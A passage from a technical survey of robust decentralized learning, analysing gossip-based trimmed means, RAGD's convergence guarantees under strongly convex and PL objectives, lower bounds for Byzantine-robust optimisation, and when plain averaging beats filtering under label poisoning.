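All the filters so far, including RWSE, work on one neighbourhood at a time, so a cluster of bad nodes can outweigh the good ones there even if the network as a whole has few bad nodes. If every node follows the protocol, the network can instead compute a robust average over *all* nodes' values. *Robust Distributed Estimation* (van Elst, Colin and Clémençon, 2025) does this for a trimmed mean of single numbers. As in RAGD, some nodes may hold corrupted numbers, but all nodes communicate correctly.

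The method, GoTrim, rests on the fact that a node can work out its own rank by comparing its value with enough others. Node $i$ of $p$ holds a value $X_i$, a travelling value that starts as a copy of $X_i$, and an estimate $Z_i$ that starts at zero. In each iteration:

1. Every node compares $X_i$ with its current travelling value and updates the share of comparisons in which $X_i$ was larger. Multiplying this share by $p$ and adding 1 gives its estimated rank.
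2. A node whose estimated rank is among the $m$ lowest or $m$ highest sets its weight to 0, and every other node sets it to $p/(p-2m)$. If the weight has changed, the node adds the change times $X_i$ to $Z_i$.
3. Two randomly chosen neighbours average their estimates $Z$ and swap their travelling values.

The swaps carry every value around the network, so each node eventually compares its value with all the others. The correction in line 2 lets a node withdraw its value from the average after detecting that it is extreme, so a poisoned node with an extreme value excludes itself. On the five numbers with $m = 1$, every node would converge to 0.6.

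The expected error after $t$ iterations falls in proportion to $1/t$, at a rate that depends on a constant $c$ measuring the network's connectivity. For 500 nodes, $c$ is about 0.004 in a fully connected network and 0.0000165 on a two-dimensional grid, so the bound on the ranking error is about 240 times larger on the grid after the same number of iterations. The bound for the trimmed mean contains $1/c^2$, which van Elst and colleagues consider pessimistic. In their experiments with 10% of values corrupted and 20% trimmed at each end, the estimate soon improved on the corrupted mean, including on temperature readings from 105 sensors in Basel.

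Their main robustness result concerns the breakdown point, the share of values that an adversary must corrupt to move a node's estimate by more than a chosen threshold. If the method trims a share $\alpha$ at each end, the breakdown point at every node satisfies, with high probability,

$$\frac1p\max\!\left(\Bigl\lfloor \lfloor\alpha p\rfloor + \tfrac12 - \frac{K}{\sqrt{t-T}}\Bigr\rfloor,\ 0\right) \;\le\; \text{breakdown point} \;\le\; \frac{\lfloor\alpha p\rfloor}{p},$$

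where $K$ depends on the required probability and $T$ is the time that information needs to spread. Early in the run the lower bound is zero, because nodes with extreme values may not have recognised this yet. It then rises to the breakdown point of a trimmed mean computed in one place. The network affects how long this takes but not the final share, nor does it matter where the corrupted nodes are. In the ring of twenty hospitals, two poisoned neighbours leave RWSE without an admissible $\varepsilon$. GoTrim only has to trim two values at each end.

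A breakdown point does not measure how large the error is before the estimate breaks down. The trimmed mean still discards unusual honest values, and it does so in every coordinate if the nodes apply it to vectors. Training would also take a lot of work, because the gradients change at every step and the network would have to rank the nodes again for each parameter. Copies of every hospital's gradient would travel through the whole network, which may be unacceptable where privacy is the reason for not pooling data. The method also fails if a node sends false values during averaging, as does clipped or unclipped averaging in RAGD's setting. For now it is a way to estimate one quantity robustly. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to combining preference rankings, not to training.

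Clipping cannot replace the ranking here. Van Elst and colleagues show that clipped gossip ends at the corrupted mean when one pair of neighbours communicates at a time and the radius is fixed. The two nodes in a pair move towards each other by the same clipped amount, so the sum of their values stays the same and clipping only delays the spread of the bad value.

Self-assessment can also work inside a training loop. *Adaptive Decentralized Federated Learning for Robust Optimization* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes, like Mao and colleagues, that the adversary corrupts nodes' data but the nodes still behave correctly. Each node averages its neighbours' models without filtering, then multiplies its own learning rate by $\exp(-\lambda_n\|g\|)$, where $g$ is its local gradient at a preliminary estimate of the model and $\lambda_n$ is a tuning parameter. A node whose data fits that estimate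 badly has a large gradient and so takes tiny steps. In simulations with 100 nodes, the errors of the competing methods grew markedly as the corrupted share rose from 10% to 30%, but this method's error did not.

The method works without an honest majority in each neighbourhood, but it needs a good preliminary estimate and a strong assumption about the data. All clean nodes must share an underlying relationship between inputs and outputs, so that one model is right for all of them and their gradients at that model are close to zero. For example, hospitals may have different mixes of patients, but a given image must imply the same diagnosis probabilities everywhere. If that fails, a clean hospital with unusual patients has a large gradient at the shared model and loses its influence, as a poisoned one does.

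## What is proved for strongly convex and Polyak–Łojasiewicz objectives

A filter limits the error in each gradient, and for strongly convex and PL objectives these errors don't build up without limit over the hundreds of steps in a training run. Each step also moves the model back towards the minimum, and this correction grows with the distance, so the model can drift only until the correction and the error balance. Mao and colleagues proved this for strongly convex objectives in the conference version and added the PL case in the journal version.

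### The average model takes an almost correct step

Let $\bar x[t]$ be the mean of all the nodes' models at iteration $t$. The averaging rounds leave it unchanged, so it moves only when the nodes take their gradient steps:

$$\bar x[t+1] = \bar x[t] - \frac{\eta}{p}\sum_{j}\hat\mu_j[t].$$

With clean data and no filter, node $j$ would step along $\sum_i a_{ij}\nabla f_i(x_i)$, where $x_i$ is node $i$'s model after averaging. Nodes with different neighbours would take different steps, but each row of the weight matrix sums to 1, so the steps add up to

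$$\sum_j\sum_i a_{ij}\nabla f_i(x_i) = \sum_i \nabla f_i(x_i).$$

Every hospital therefore counts exactly once in the movement of the mean, even if only a few others receive its gradient.

The actual step differs from the ideal one for two reasons. Each node's filter is off by up to $c(\varepsilon)(\kappa + 2L_1r)$. In addition, node $i$ computes its gradient at $x_i$, which can be a distance $r$ from $\bar x$, and this changes the gradient by up to $L_1r$. Adding both errors over all $p$ nodes gives

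$$\bar x[t+1] = \bar x[t] - \frac{\eta}{p}\bigl(\nabla f(\bar x[t]) - l[t]\bigr), \qquad \|l[t]\| \le \xi = p\,c(\varepsilon)(\kappa + 2L_1 r) + pL_1 r.$$

The theorem sets $\eta = p/L$, where $L$ is the smoothness constant of the sum $f$. The mean then takes an ordinary gradient step of size $1/L$ on $f$, apart from the error $l[t]$.

The bound $\xi$ covers the case where all the filters err in the same direction. This happens in a fully connected network with equal weights, provided the filters break ties in the same way, because the nodes filter almost identical gradients. In a sparser network, some of the errors may cancel, which the bound does not take into account.

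### Why the errors don't accumulate

Suppose first that $f$ is $\nu$-strongly convex. Let $x$ be the mean before a step and $x^+ = x - \frac1L\nabla f(x)$ the point that an error-free step would reach. Smoothness limits how high $f$ can be at $x^+$, and strong convexity limits how far $f(x)$ can be above the minimum for a given slope. Combining the two gives

$$0 \le f(x^+) - f(x^*) \le \nabla f(x)^{\!\top}(x-x^*) - \frac{1}{2L}\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 - \frac{\nu}{2}\|x-x^*\|^2.$$

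This is exactly what is needed to bound the distance after the step:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\|x^+-x^*\|^2 &= \|x-x^*\|^2 - \frac2L\Bigl(\nabla f(x)^{\!\top}(x-x^*) - \frac{1}{2L}\|\nabla f(x)\|^2\Bigr)\\
&\le \Bigl(1-\frac{\nu}{L}\Bigr)\|x-x^*\|^2.
\end{aligned}
$$

An error-free step therefore multiplies the distance to the minimiser by at most $\beta = \sqrt{1-\nu/L}$, and the error $l[t]$ adds at most $\xi/L$. If $d_t$ is the distance at iteration $t$, then

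$$d_{t+1} \le \beta d_t + \frac{\xi}{L}.$$

Later steps shrink earlier errors along with everything else, so the errors add up to at most $\frac{\xi}{L}(1 + \beta + \beta^2 + \dots) = \frac{\xi}{(1-\beta)L}$. Each node's model is within $r$ of the mean, so at every node $j$, poisoned or not,

$$\|x_j^\tau[t] - x^*\| \le \beta^t\|x_j^0[0]-x^*\| + \frac{\xi}{(1-\beta)L} + r.$$

If $f$ satisfies only the PL inequality, it may have many minimisers, and a step need not bring the model closer to any particular one. The proof follows the objective's height above its minimum instead. Putting the step with its error into the smoothness inequality gives

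$$f(\bar x[t+1]) \le f(\bar x[t]) - \frac{1}{2L}\|\nabla f(\bar x[t])\|^2 + \frac{1}{2L}\|l[t]\|^2.$$

The products of the gradient and the error cancel. By the PL inequality, the gradient term removes at least a fraction $\mu/L$ of the gap between the objective and its minimum, while the error adds at most $\xi^2/(2L)$. The gap therefore settles at or below $\xi^2/(2\mu)$.

To convert height into distance, Mao and colleagues use a known consequence of the PL inequality. At a distance $D$ from the set of minimisers $S^*$, the function is at least $\frac{\mu}{2}D^2$ above its minimum. With $D(x, S^*)$ for the distance from $x$ to the nearest minimiser, the result is

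$$D(x_j^\tau[t],S^*) \le \sqrt{\frac{L}{\mu}}\,\Bigl(1-\frac{\mu}{L}\Bigr)^{t/2} D(x_j^0[0],S^*) + \frac{\xi}{\mu} + r.$$

Both results require at least $\tau_0$ averaging rounds per step, which keep the models within $r$ of one another.

### The PL radius is the smaller one

The PL result also applies to strongly convex functions, with $\mu = \nu$ and a single minimiser. Since $\nu/L = 1-\beta^2$, the two radii (leaving out the final $r$) have the ratio

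$$\frac{\xi/((1-\beta)L)}{\xi/\nu} = \frac{1-\beta^2}{1-\beta} = 1+\beta.$$

The theorem's radius for strongly convex functions is thus up to twice as large as its radius under the weaker assumption, though Mao and colleagues don't remark on this. The difference arises because the proof bounds the distance after one step too loosely. A standard sharper argument shows that, for smooth and strongly convex functions, a step of size $1/L$ multiplies the distance by at most $1-\nu/L$, whereas the proof uses $\sqrt{1-\nu/L}$. Using the smaller factor in the same recursion gives a radius of $\xi/\nu + r$, without the factor $\sqrt{L/\mu}$ that multiplies the starting distance in the PL result.

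The term $\xi/\nu$ can't be improved without knowing more about the errors. If $f(x) = \frac{\nu}{2}x^2$ and the error is $\xi$ in the same direction at every step, the mean settles where the gradient $\nu x$ equals $\xi$, which is exactly $\xi/\nu$ from the minimiser. Smaller steps don't reduce this distance, because they scale the gradient and the error equally. They would help against random noise with mean zero, but a filter that drops the same unusual hospital at every step repeats the same error.

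### A worked example

Let the average objective $f/p$ have $\nu = 1$ and $L = 4$, let each local function have $L_1 = 4$, and take $\kappa = 1$ and $r = 0.01$. Using constants for the average instead of the sum doesn't change the radii, because $\xi$, $L$, $\nu$ and $\mu$ are all divided by $p$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the filter constant is 0.606, so

$$\frac{\xi}{p} = 0.606 \times 1.08 + 0.04 \approx 0.695, \qquad \beta = \sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.866.$$

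The radius for strongly convex functions is $0.695/(0.134 \times 4) + 0.01 \approx 1.31$, and the PL radius is $0.695 + 0.01 \approx 0.70$. Both are calculated from the theorem's formulas, since Mao and colleagues give no numerical example. They include the $2\varepsilon$ term that the published convergence bounds leave out. Without it, the radii would be about 0.90 and 0.49.

| Contaminated weight $\varepsilon$ | Strongly convex radius | PL radius | Limit for any algorithm |
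|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.31 | 0.70 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 3.35 | 1.80 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 8.10 | 4.34 | 0.3 |

The errors at $\varepsilon = 0$ come only from the disagreement between the models, and more averaging rounds would make them smaller.

The last column extends the earlier limit of $\varepsilon\kappa$ from a single use of the filter to whole runs. If every local function is a quadratic with curvature $\nu$, an unavoidable gradient error of $\varepsilon\kappa$ causes an unavoidable distance of $\varepsilon\kappa/\nu$ from the minimiser.

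An unpoisoned hospital could instead ignore the network and minimise its own function. Its own gradient is zero at its local minimiser, so the average gradient there has norm at most $\kappa$. Under strong convexity, that norm is at least $\nu$ times the distance to $x^*$, so the local minimiser is within $\kappa/\nu = 1$ of $x^*$. The PL radius of 0.70 shows that cooperation improves on this guarantee, but only for $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.13. The strongly convex radius of 1.31 is too large to show the improvement.

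As with single gradients, RAGD's bound also holds at poisoned hospitals, where local training has no guarantee.

### What the theorem leaves out

Mao and colleagues say in their introduction that the algorithm handles convex objectives, but the theorem requires strong convexity or the PL inequality. Convexity alone is too weak for a bound of this kind. If the average objective is $\sqrt{1+x^2}$, its slope never reaches 1, so a constant gradient error of 1 pushes the model outwards forever. With $x^4/4$, the model stops where $x^3$ equals the error, so an error of 0.001 shifts it by 0.1. Gaucher and colleagues state in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* that convergence guarantees for the loss or the parameters are possible only under strong convexity, but the PL results show that this is slightly too strict. Objectives that don't satisfy the PL inequality need a different measure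 of success.

The nodes must know a valid $\varepsilon$ to run the filter. The filter doesn't use $\kappa$, but the nodes need upper bounds on $\kappa$, the smoothness constants and how slowly the network averages to choose the number of averaging rounds the theorem requires. The step size also depends on $p$ and $L$. If the assumed $\kappa$ is too small, the models may drift more than $r$ apart, in which case the stated radius no longer holds.

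The requirement that $\kappa$ hold throughout the region that the models visit is also circular, because the size of this region depends on the error, which depends on $\kappa$. Mao and colleagues address this in a remark that the theorem implicitly assumes a working region large enough to contain the models. In some common problems, enlarging the region also raises $\kappa$. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that this can happen in least-squares regression, for the same reason as with $x^2$ and $2x^2$ earlier. Logistic regression doesn't have this problem, because no sample's gradient is longer than its input vector.

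When $\kappa$ grows with the region, the theorem can still apply if the local functions have similar curvature. Let $\kappa_*$ be the dissimilarity at $x^*$, and suppose it grows by at most $\Delta$ per unit of distance from $x^*$. If $r$ is negligible, a ball of radius $R$ around $x^*$ is a consistent working region when $c(\varepsilon)(\kappa_* + \Delta R)/\nu \le R$. Unless $\kappa_* = 0$, such an $R$ exists only if $c(\varepsilon)\Delta < \nu$. For $\Delta = \nu$, this requires $\varepsilon$ below about 0.146. The claim that RAGD tolerates attacks on up to half of the nodes therefore depends on $\Delta$ being small.

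The theorem's radius is larger than necessary in such cases because it uses the largest $\kappa$ in the region, while the filter's error shrinks as the models approach $x^*$. Accounting for this decrease in the recursion gives a final radius of $c(\varepsilon)\kappa_*/(\nu - c(\varepsilon)\Delta)$. For example, if $\nu = \kappa_* = \Delta = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the run starts 10 units from $x^*$, the largest $\kappa$ is 11, and the theorem's PL radius is about 6.7, compared with about 1.5 for the refined radius.

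For PL functions, the region may not even be bounded. Mao and colleagues say that a similar analysis applies, but the bound limits only the distance to the nearest minimiser, not movement from one minimiser to another. Take the five clean nodes with gradients 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.5, whose mean is 0.46 and for which RWSE returned 0.325. Call these values $b_i$ and give each node the function

$$f_i(x,y) = \tfrac12x^2 + (b_i - 0.46)\,y.$$

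The terms in $y$ cancel in the sum, which satisfies the PL inequality and is minimised everywhere on the line $x = 0$. At each step the filter drops the same hospital and returns $-0.135$ for the slope in $y$. With the prescribed step size, $y$ rises by 0.135 per iteration and reaches 135 after a thousand, although no gradient is poisoned. The objective stays at its minimum, so this is consistent with the theorem, but the model never converges. In a problem where $\kappa$ is finite only on a bounded region, such drift could invalidate the guarantee. The theorem therefore needs another assumption, such as a bounded set of minimisers or a $\kappa$ that holds everywhere.

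### Poisoned gradients as inexact gradients

Nothing in the convergence proof depends on why the gradient is wrong. Gaucher and colleagues make this observation the basis of a general theory for networks with a server. In optimisation, an inexact gradient oracle is any procedure that returns an approximate gradient $\tilde\nabla F(x)$ of the function $F$ to be minimised, with an error that satisfies

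$$\|\tilde\nabla F(x) - \nabla F(x)\|^2 \le \zeta^2 + \alpha\|\nabla F(x)\|^2.$$

The absolute error $\zeta$ remains even at the minimiser, while the relative error, controlled by $\alpha$, vanishes there.

A robust filter fits this definition under two conditions. First, its squared error must be at most $\omega$ times the mean squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean. Second, that mean squared distance must be at most $G^2 + B^2\|\nabla F(x)\|^2$, where $F$ is now the average over honest nodes. The second condition is called $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity and, unlike a fixed $\kappa$, lets the honest gradients differ more as the average gradient grows. Together, the two bounds give an inexact oracle with $\zeta^2 = \omega G^2$ and $\alpha = \omega B^2$.

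Results about inexact gradients then carry over directly. If $F$ is $\mu$-strongly convex and $L$-smooth, $\omega B^2 < 1$ and the step size $\eta$ is at most $1/L$, gradient descent satisfies

$$F(x_K) - F(x^*) \le \bigl(1-\eta\mu(1-\omega B^2)\bigr)^K\bigl(F(x_0)-F(x^*)\bigr) + \frac{\omega G^2}{\mu(1-\omega B^2)}.$$

Allouah and colleagues had already proved a version for PL functions with steps of size $1/L$, in which the last term is half as large. With $B = 0$, this term becomes $\omega G^2/(2\mu)$. RAGD's bound on the objective has the same form, with $(\xi/p)^2$ in place of $\omega G^2$. RAGD's convergence proof is therefore the standard argument for gradients with an absolute error. RAGD's contribution is the proof that a network without a server can keep this error bounded.

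For convex local functions, Allouah and colleagues also give a bound that depends only on how much the honest gradients differ at the minimiser, so differences far from it don't enlarge the final error. The bound requires a filter with a small $\omega$ if the local functions are much steeper than the average function is curved. The factor $1-\omega B^2$ in the convergence rate suggests that attackers can also slow training. Allouah and colleagues saw this in an experiment, but it is not known whether better algorithms could avoid it.

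### The best error any algorithm can guarantee

Allouah and colleagues prove a matching limit. If a share $\delta$ of the nodes is bad, no algorithm has any guarantee unless $\delta < 1/(2+B^2)$, and below that share some smooth and strongly convex problems force an error of

$$F(\hat x) - F(x^*) \ge \frac{G^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-(2+B^2)\delta}.$$

In the proof, a share $\delta$ of the nodes have a steep quadratic centred at a point $z$, an equal share have an equally steep one centred at 0, and the rest have a flatter one, also centred at 0. Either of the two steep groups could be the bad one. If the group at $z$ is bad, the honest minimiser is 0. If the steep group at 0 is bad, the honest minimiser lies between 0 and $z$, and it gets closer to $z$ as the remaining nodes' functions get flatter. A larger $B$ allows a greater difference in steepness. Once $\delta$ reaches $1/(2+B^2)$,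 the two possible minimisers can be arbitrarily far apart.

The bad nodes in this construction follow fixed functions, so the limit holds for data poisoning as well as for Byzantine nodes, as long as the target is the average over honest nodes. It also holds without a server, because restricting messages to neighbours gives an algorithm no extra information. With a finite $\kappa$ on the whole space, $B$ can be zero and the threshold is one half, which is consistent with RAGD's theorem.

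The threshold can be much lower when the data differs strongly between workers. In an experiment by Allouah and colleagues, ten honest workers each had images of a single handwritten digit, and Byzantine workers reversed the sign of the gradient. Logistic regression failed with all four filters tested once the Byzantine share exceeded a quarter. A threshold of a quarter corresponds to $B^2 = 2$. The result fits the theory, but it doesn't show that a better filter would also have failed.

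The guarantee for gradient descent matches the lower limit up to a constant factor when $\delta$ is well below the threshold. Matching the threshold itself requires a filter with $\omega = \delta/(1-2\delta)$, the smallest possible value, and Allouah and colleagues know of none.

### Why one bound is linear and the other isn't

For a fixed $G$ and $B = 0$, the server-based limit on the objective is proportional to $\delta$, so the distance to the minimiser grows like $\sqrt\delta$. For small $\varepsilon$, RAGD's bound on the distance grows like $\varepsilon$, so its bound on the objective grows like $\varepsilon^2$. RAGD therefore seems to do better than the server-based limit allows for any algorithm.

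The hard problem behind the limit resolves the contradiction. With $B = 0$, all its functions are equally steep, and the honest gradients are at most $\kappa = \mu\|z\|$ apart. When the group at $z$ is honest, it makes up a share $\delta/(1-\delta)$ of the honest nodes, so

$$G^2 = \frac{\delta(1-2\delta)}{(1-\delta)^2}\,\kappa^2.$$

For small $\delta$, $G$ is about $\sqrt\delta\,\kappa$. Substituting this into the lower bound gives an error of at least $\frac{\delta^2\kappa^2}{8\mu(1-\delta)^2}$ in the objective and $\frac{\delta\kappa}{2\mu(1-\delta)}$ in distance. The distance bound is therefore linear in $\kappa$, as RAGD's bound is. If $G$ stays fixed while $\delta$ shrinks, the unusual nodes must become more and more extreme, which a fixed $\kappa$ rules out.

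The linear bound has a practical advantage only if many nodes differ from one another and few are poisoned. Suppose the honest gradients form two equal groups $\kappa$ apart, so that $G = \kappa/2$, in a fully connected network with equal weights. With 1% of the nodes bad, the guaranteed distance is about $0.04\kappa/\mu$ with RWSE and $0.08\kappa/\mu$ with the clipping filter of Gaucher and colleagues, whose guarantee is adjusted here to RAGD's target. With 10% bad, the distances are about $0.46\kappa/\mu$ and $0.37\kappa/\mu$, because RWSE's larger constant outweighs its better rate.

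Gaucher and colleagues measured how the error grows with the share of attackers, using logistic regression on handwritten digits with 40 honest clients, a server and the clipping filter. The attackers sent gradients shifted from the honest mean by an optimised multiple of the honest spread. When all clients had similar data, the objective's excess over its minimum levelled off at 0.35% of its initial value with one attacker and at 7.7% when attackers made up a ninth of all clients. The share of attackers rose 4.6-fold and the error 22-fold, close to the square of 4.6. This is consistent with a distance to the minimiser that grows linearly with the share of attackers, but two measurements can't establish a rate, and a non-zero $B$ would also make the error grow faster than $\delta$.

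Differences between the clients' data mattered just as much. With one attacker among 41 clients, the error was 0.35% when the data was alike, and rose to 1.6%, 4.6% and then 47% as the data became less alike.

### Reaching the same error in fewer steps

Gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to the condition number $L/\mu$. Accelerated methods use information from earlier steps to make this proportional to $\sqrt{L/\mu}$, so a problem with a condition number of 10,000 takes on the order of 100 steps instead of 10,000. Earlier theory suggested that accelerated methods would also amplify a constant gradient error.

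Gaucher and colleagues prove that an accelerated method can reach a final error of order $\zeta^2/\mu$, the same as gradient descent, if the relative error $\alpha$ is below about $\sqrt{\mu/L}$. Comparable earlier results required $\alpha$ to be below $\mu/L$ or an even smaller threshold. The new condition is still stricter than the one for gradient descent, so acceleration tolerates fewer bad nodes when $B$ is large. If $\kappa$ is finite everywhere, $\alpha$ can be zero, so the condition always holds.

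Another way to save steps is to give the server an approximate copy of the objective, for example the loss of one trusted client. The server then does more computation between messages, and the number of steps depends on how closely the copy's curvature matches the true objective's. In the experiment with 40 clients, similar data and no attackers, gradient descent took 2,428 iterations to reach a relative error of 0.01%. The accelerated method took 367, and the method with an approximate copy took 32.

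With one attacker and mildly unequal data, all the methods levelled off at about 1.6% of the initial excess. In that setting, the filter and the data determined the final error, and the choice of method affected only how quickly training reached it. But on more unequal data, the method that combined acceleration with an approximate copy ended with nearly three times the error of the others.

RAGD uses plain gradient descent, and acceleration could eliminate many of its averaging rounds. But accelerated methods keep several sequences of points, and a network without a server would have to keep the nodes' copies of each sequence close together. The server-based theorem doesn't show that this works.

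### The experiment with handwritten zeros and ones

Mao and colleagues test RAGD on one task, distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST dataset. They divide 10,000 training images equally among 20 nodes in a randomly generated network and keep 2,000 images for testing. The nodes train a logistic regression model with $\tau = 10$ averaging rounds per step. The attack replaces two nodes' gradients with random vectors from a standard Gaussian distribution.

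| Setting | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | above 98% |
| Attack, no defence | about 60% |
| Attack, RAGD | about 95% |

Accuracy under RAGD rose quickly for about 50 iterations and stabilised after about 400. Mao and colleagues interpret the early rise as the effect of the shrinking first term of their bound, and the remaining gap to 98% as the effect of the constant terms.

The filter clearly helps here, but this attack is easy to filter. With 785 parameters, a standard Gaussian vector has a length of about 28, and two independent ones are about 40 apart. Unless the honest gradients are just as widely spread, the two bad vectors form the farthest pair, and RWSE drops one of them first and then probably the other. Fixed poisoned data, such as images with swapped labels, could produce gradients much closer to the honest ones. The theorem covers random vectors drawn afresh at every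 step, since its proof allows any bad gradient at each step, but these vectors don't come from any fixed function and don't represent the threat that motivates the method.

The experiment also doesn't compare RWSE with another filter, so it can't show whether RWSE does better than a trimmed mean or clipping. Nor does it include a node that trains alone, though if each node had a mixture of both digits, a clean one could probably learn to tell them apart from its own 500 images. Mao and colleagues don't report how they distributed the digits or which $\varepsilon$ they used. Their introduction describes a different attack, in which the adversary alters the datasets at three nodes.

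The experiment also doesn't measure the quantity in the theorem. Multiplying all the parameters of a logistic regression model by 10 doesn't change which class it predicts, so a model can be accurate and still far from the minimiser. Without a regularising term, the loss also generally lacks the strong convexity that Mao and colleagues claim for it. If some linear rule separates all the training images of zeros from those of ones, larger parameters always reduce the loss further, so it has no minimiser and the distance to $x^*$ is undefined. The server-based experiments of Gaucher and colleagues avoid both problems by adding a regularising term and reporting the objective's excess over its minimum. The same measurement for RAGD, with fixed poisoned datasets, would test the theorem directly.

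## When plain averaging does better than filtering

Filtering can leave a larger error than plain averaging. In the earlier run with five nodes, RWSE cut the error from 1.9 to 0.01 when the poisoned node sent 10. If that node sends 1.1 instead, RWSE's error is 0.265, whereas the plain mean's is 0.12. A mildly wrong gradient shifts the mean only slightly, but it looks much like an honest one, so a filter may well drop an honest gradient instead.

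Peng and colleagues study attackers who can change only the labels in a node's data. They find that the plain weighted mean can beat established filters when the data differs greatly between nodes and the honest nodes are poorly connected.

### Local and global contamination

The global contamination rate $\delta$ is the share of poisoned nodes in the whole network. The local contamination rate $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest share of poisoned nodes in any unpoisoned node's neighbourhood, which includes the node itself. RAGD's contaminated weight $\varepsilon$ resembles the local rate, but it measures weight instead of counting nodes, and it also covers the neighbourhoods of poisoned nodes.

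Suppose one of ten equally weighted nodes is poisoned. Let the displacement $D$ be the distance between the gradient it sends and the one its original function would have given. With a plain weighted mean, every node's gradient counts equally in the network's average step, so this step is off by $D/10$ on any graph, whereas a filter's guarantee depends on the graph.

| Network of ten nodes | $\varepsilon$ | RWSE's guaranteed error | Error of the plain mean |
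|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph, weights 1/10 | 0.1 | $0.61\kappa$ | $D/10$ |
| Ring, weights 1/3 | 1/3 | $5.7\kappa$ | $D/10$ |

By these guarantees, the mean is better on the complete graph if $D$ is below about $6\kappa$, and on the ring if $D$ is below about $57\kappa$. The ring threshold is too pessimistic about RWSE, because only three of the ten nodes receive the poisoned gradient. With the smaller constant for equal weights, the filters at those three nodes are off by at most $2.83\kappa$ each, and the other seven by at most $\kappa/3$ each. The average of these bounds is $1.08\kappa$, which lowers the threshold to about $11\kappa$.

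These comparisons are between worst cases, but a filter on a ring can actually do this much worse than plain averaging. Suppose thirty hospitals form a ring with weights of 1/3, and hospital $i$ holds the function $\tfrac12(x-m_i)^2$. Every third hospital has $m_i = 1$ and the rest have $m_i = 0$. One of the ten hospitals with $m_i = 1$ is poisoned, and its value was 0 before it was poisoned, so the right answer is $9/30 = 0.3$.

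If all models start at 0, every hospital receives two gradients of 0 and one of $-1$. RWSE drops the $-1$ everywhere, no model ever moves, and the final error is 0.3. Plain averaging ends at $10/30$, with an error of 0.03. The filter has to allow for one bad vector in three because a few neighbourhoods contain one, so it also drops a third of the vectors in neighbourhoods that contain none. The plain mean has the larger error only if the poisoned hospital's $m_i$ is above 9.

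The global rate $\delta$ can also be higher than $\delta_{\max}$. Suppose five honest nodes are all linked to one another, five poisoned nodes are too, and a single link joins the two groups. Then $\delta_{\max} = 1/6$ but $\delta = 1/2$, and plain averaging gives the poisoned group half of the influence. RAGD has no guarantee here either, because the poisoned nodes' neighbours are mostly poisoned. Honest nodes that filter the models they receive, however, can block most of the poisoned group's influence.

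### How far a wrong label can move a gradient

The mean is safe only if $D$ is limited, and $D$ is often limited in label attacks. Softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes, has one parameter vector per class. For a sample with features $a$ (such as pixel values) and label $b$, the gradient with respect to the vector for class $k$ is $(q_k - 1)\,a$ if $k = b$ and $q_k\,a$ otherwise, where $q_k$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $k$.

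Changing the label from $b$ to $b'$ therefore adds $a$ to one block of the gradient and subtracts it from another. This moves the gradient by exactly $\sqrt2\,\|a\|$, whatever the current model. A node's average gradient can therefore move by at most $\sqrt2$ times the average length of its feature vectors, even if an attacker chooses the labels with full knowledge of the model.

Honest gradients can differ just as much. Suppose each node has images of only one digit, and the average images of two digits are similar. At the all-zero starting model, where every $q_k$ is equal, the gradients of two honest nodes with different digits are about $\sqrt2\,\|\bar a\|$ apart, where $\bar a$ is the average image. Mislabelling all of a node's digits moves its gradient about as far, so the gradient is no more unusual than an honest node's. If every node instead has a similar mix of all ten digits, the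 honest gradients are nearly equal and a mislabelled node's gradient stands out.

In the formal analysis, $A$ is the largest distance between a poisoned gradient and the average honest gradient at any model. We write $H$ for the largest distance between an honest gradient and that average, because $\xi$ already stands for RAGD's gradient error. Any two honest gradients are therefore at most $2H$ apart, which matters because $\kappa$ is defined over pairs of nodes.

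For softmax regression with non-negative features, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* that $A$ and $H$ are each at most $2\sqrt K$ times the length of the longest average feature vector, where $K$ is the number of classes. They conclude that $A$ is of the same order as $H$ or smaller if each class belongs to a single honest node and feature vectors have similar lengths across nodes. In their experiments, the measured $H$ rose as the nodes' data became less alike and came close to $A$ when each node had its own class.

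### What the bounds compare

Peng and colleagues aim for the minimiser of $\bar f$, the average over honest nodes only. If all models coincide, the error of the plain mean's step relative to this target is

$$\frac1p\Bigl(\sum_{i\notin S_b}\nabla f_i + \sum_{i\in S_b}\nabla\tilde f_i\Bigr) - \nabla\bar f \;=\; \frac1p\sum_{i\in S_b}\bigl(\nabla\tilde f_i - \nabla\bar f\bigr),$$

which has a length of at most $\delta A$. Over a long run with small steps, the average squared gradient norm (a measure of progress that doesn't require convexity) is then of order $\delta^2A^2$. The bound holds for any $\delta$ below 1, so it doesn't even need an honest majority.

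Peng and colleagues call this error independent of the topology, which is true of the part that remains after a long run. But the network still affects how many iterations are needed before the guarantee applies. With smoothness constant $L$, the theorem requires at least $L^2$ iterations on a complete graph and about $1{,}100\,L^2$ on a ring of ten nodes with weights of 1/3.

For filters that act on models, the corresponding bound is the one given earlier, of order $\bigl(\rho^2/(1-\lambda-4\rho)^2+\beta^2\bigr)H^2$. It holds only if $\lambda < 1$ and the contraction constant $\rho$ is below $(1-\lambda)/4$. The quantity $\lambda$ describes how far one round of honest averaging is from giving every node the long-run average. If $\pi_v$ is honest node $v$'s share of the long-run influence and $M_{jv}$ is the weight that node $j$ in effect gives to it, then

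$$\lambda = \max_j\sum_v |M_{jv}-\pi_v|.$$

Both sets of weights sum to 1, so this sum is at least twice the influence of the honest nodes that $j$ doesn't receive from. The condition $\lambda < 1$ therefore requires each honest node, together with its direct neighbours, to hold more than half of the honest influence. Few sparse networks meet this condition. Even a ring of ten honest nodes with weights of 1/3 has $\lambda = 1.4$, although ordinary averaging works there. When the condition fails, the theorem doesn't guarantee that filters work, but that isn't evidence that they perform badly.

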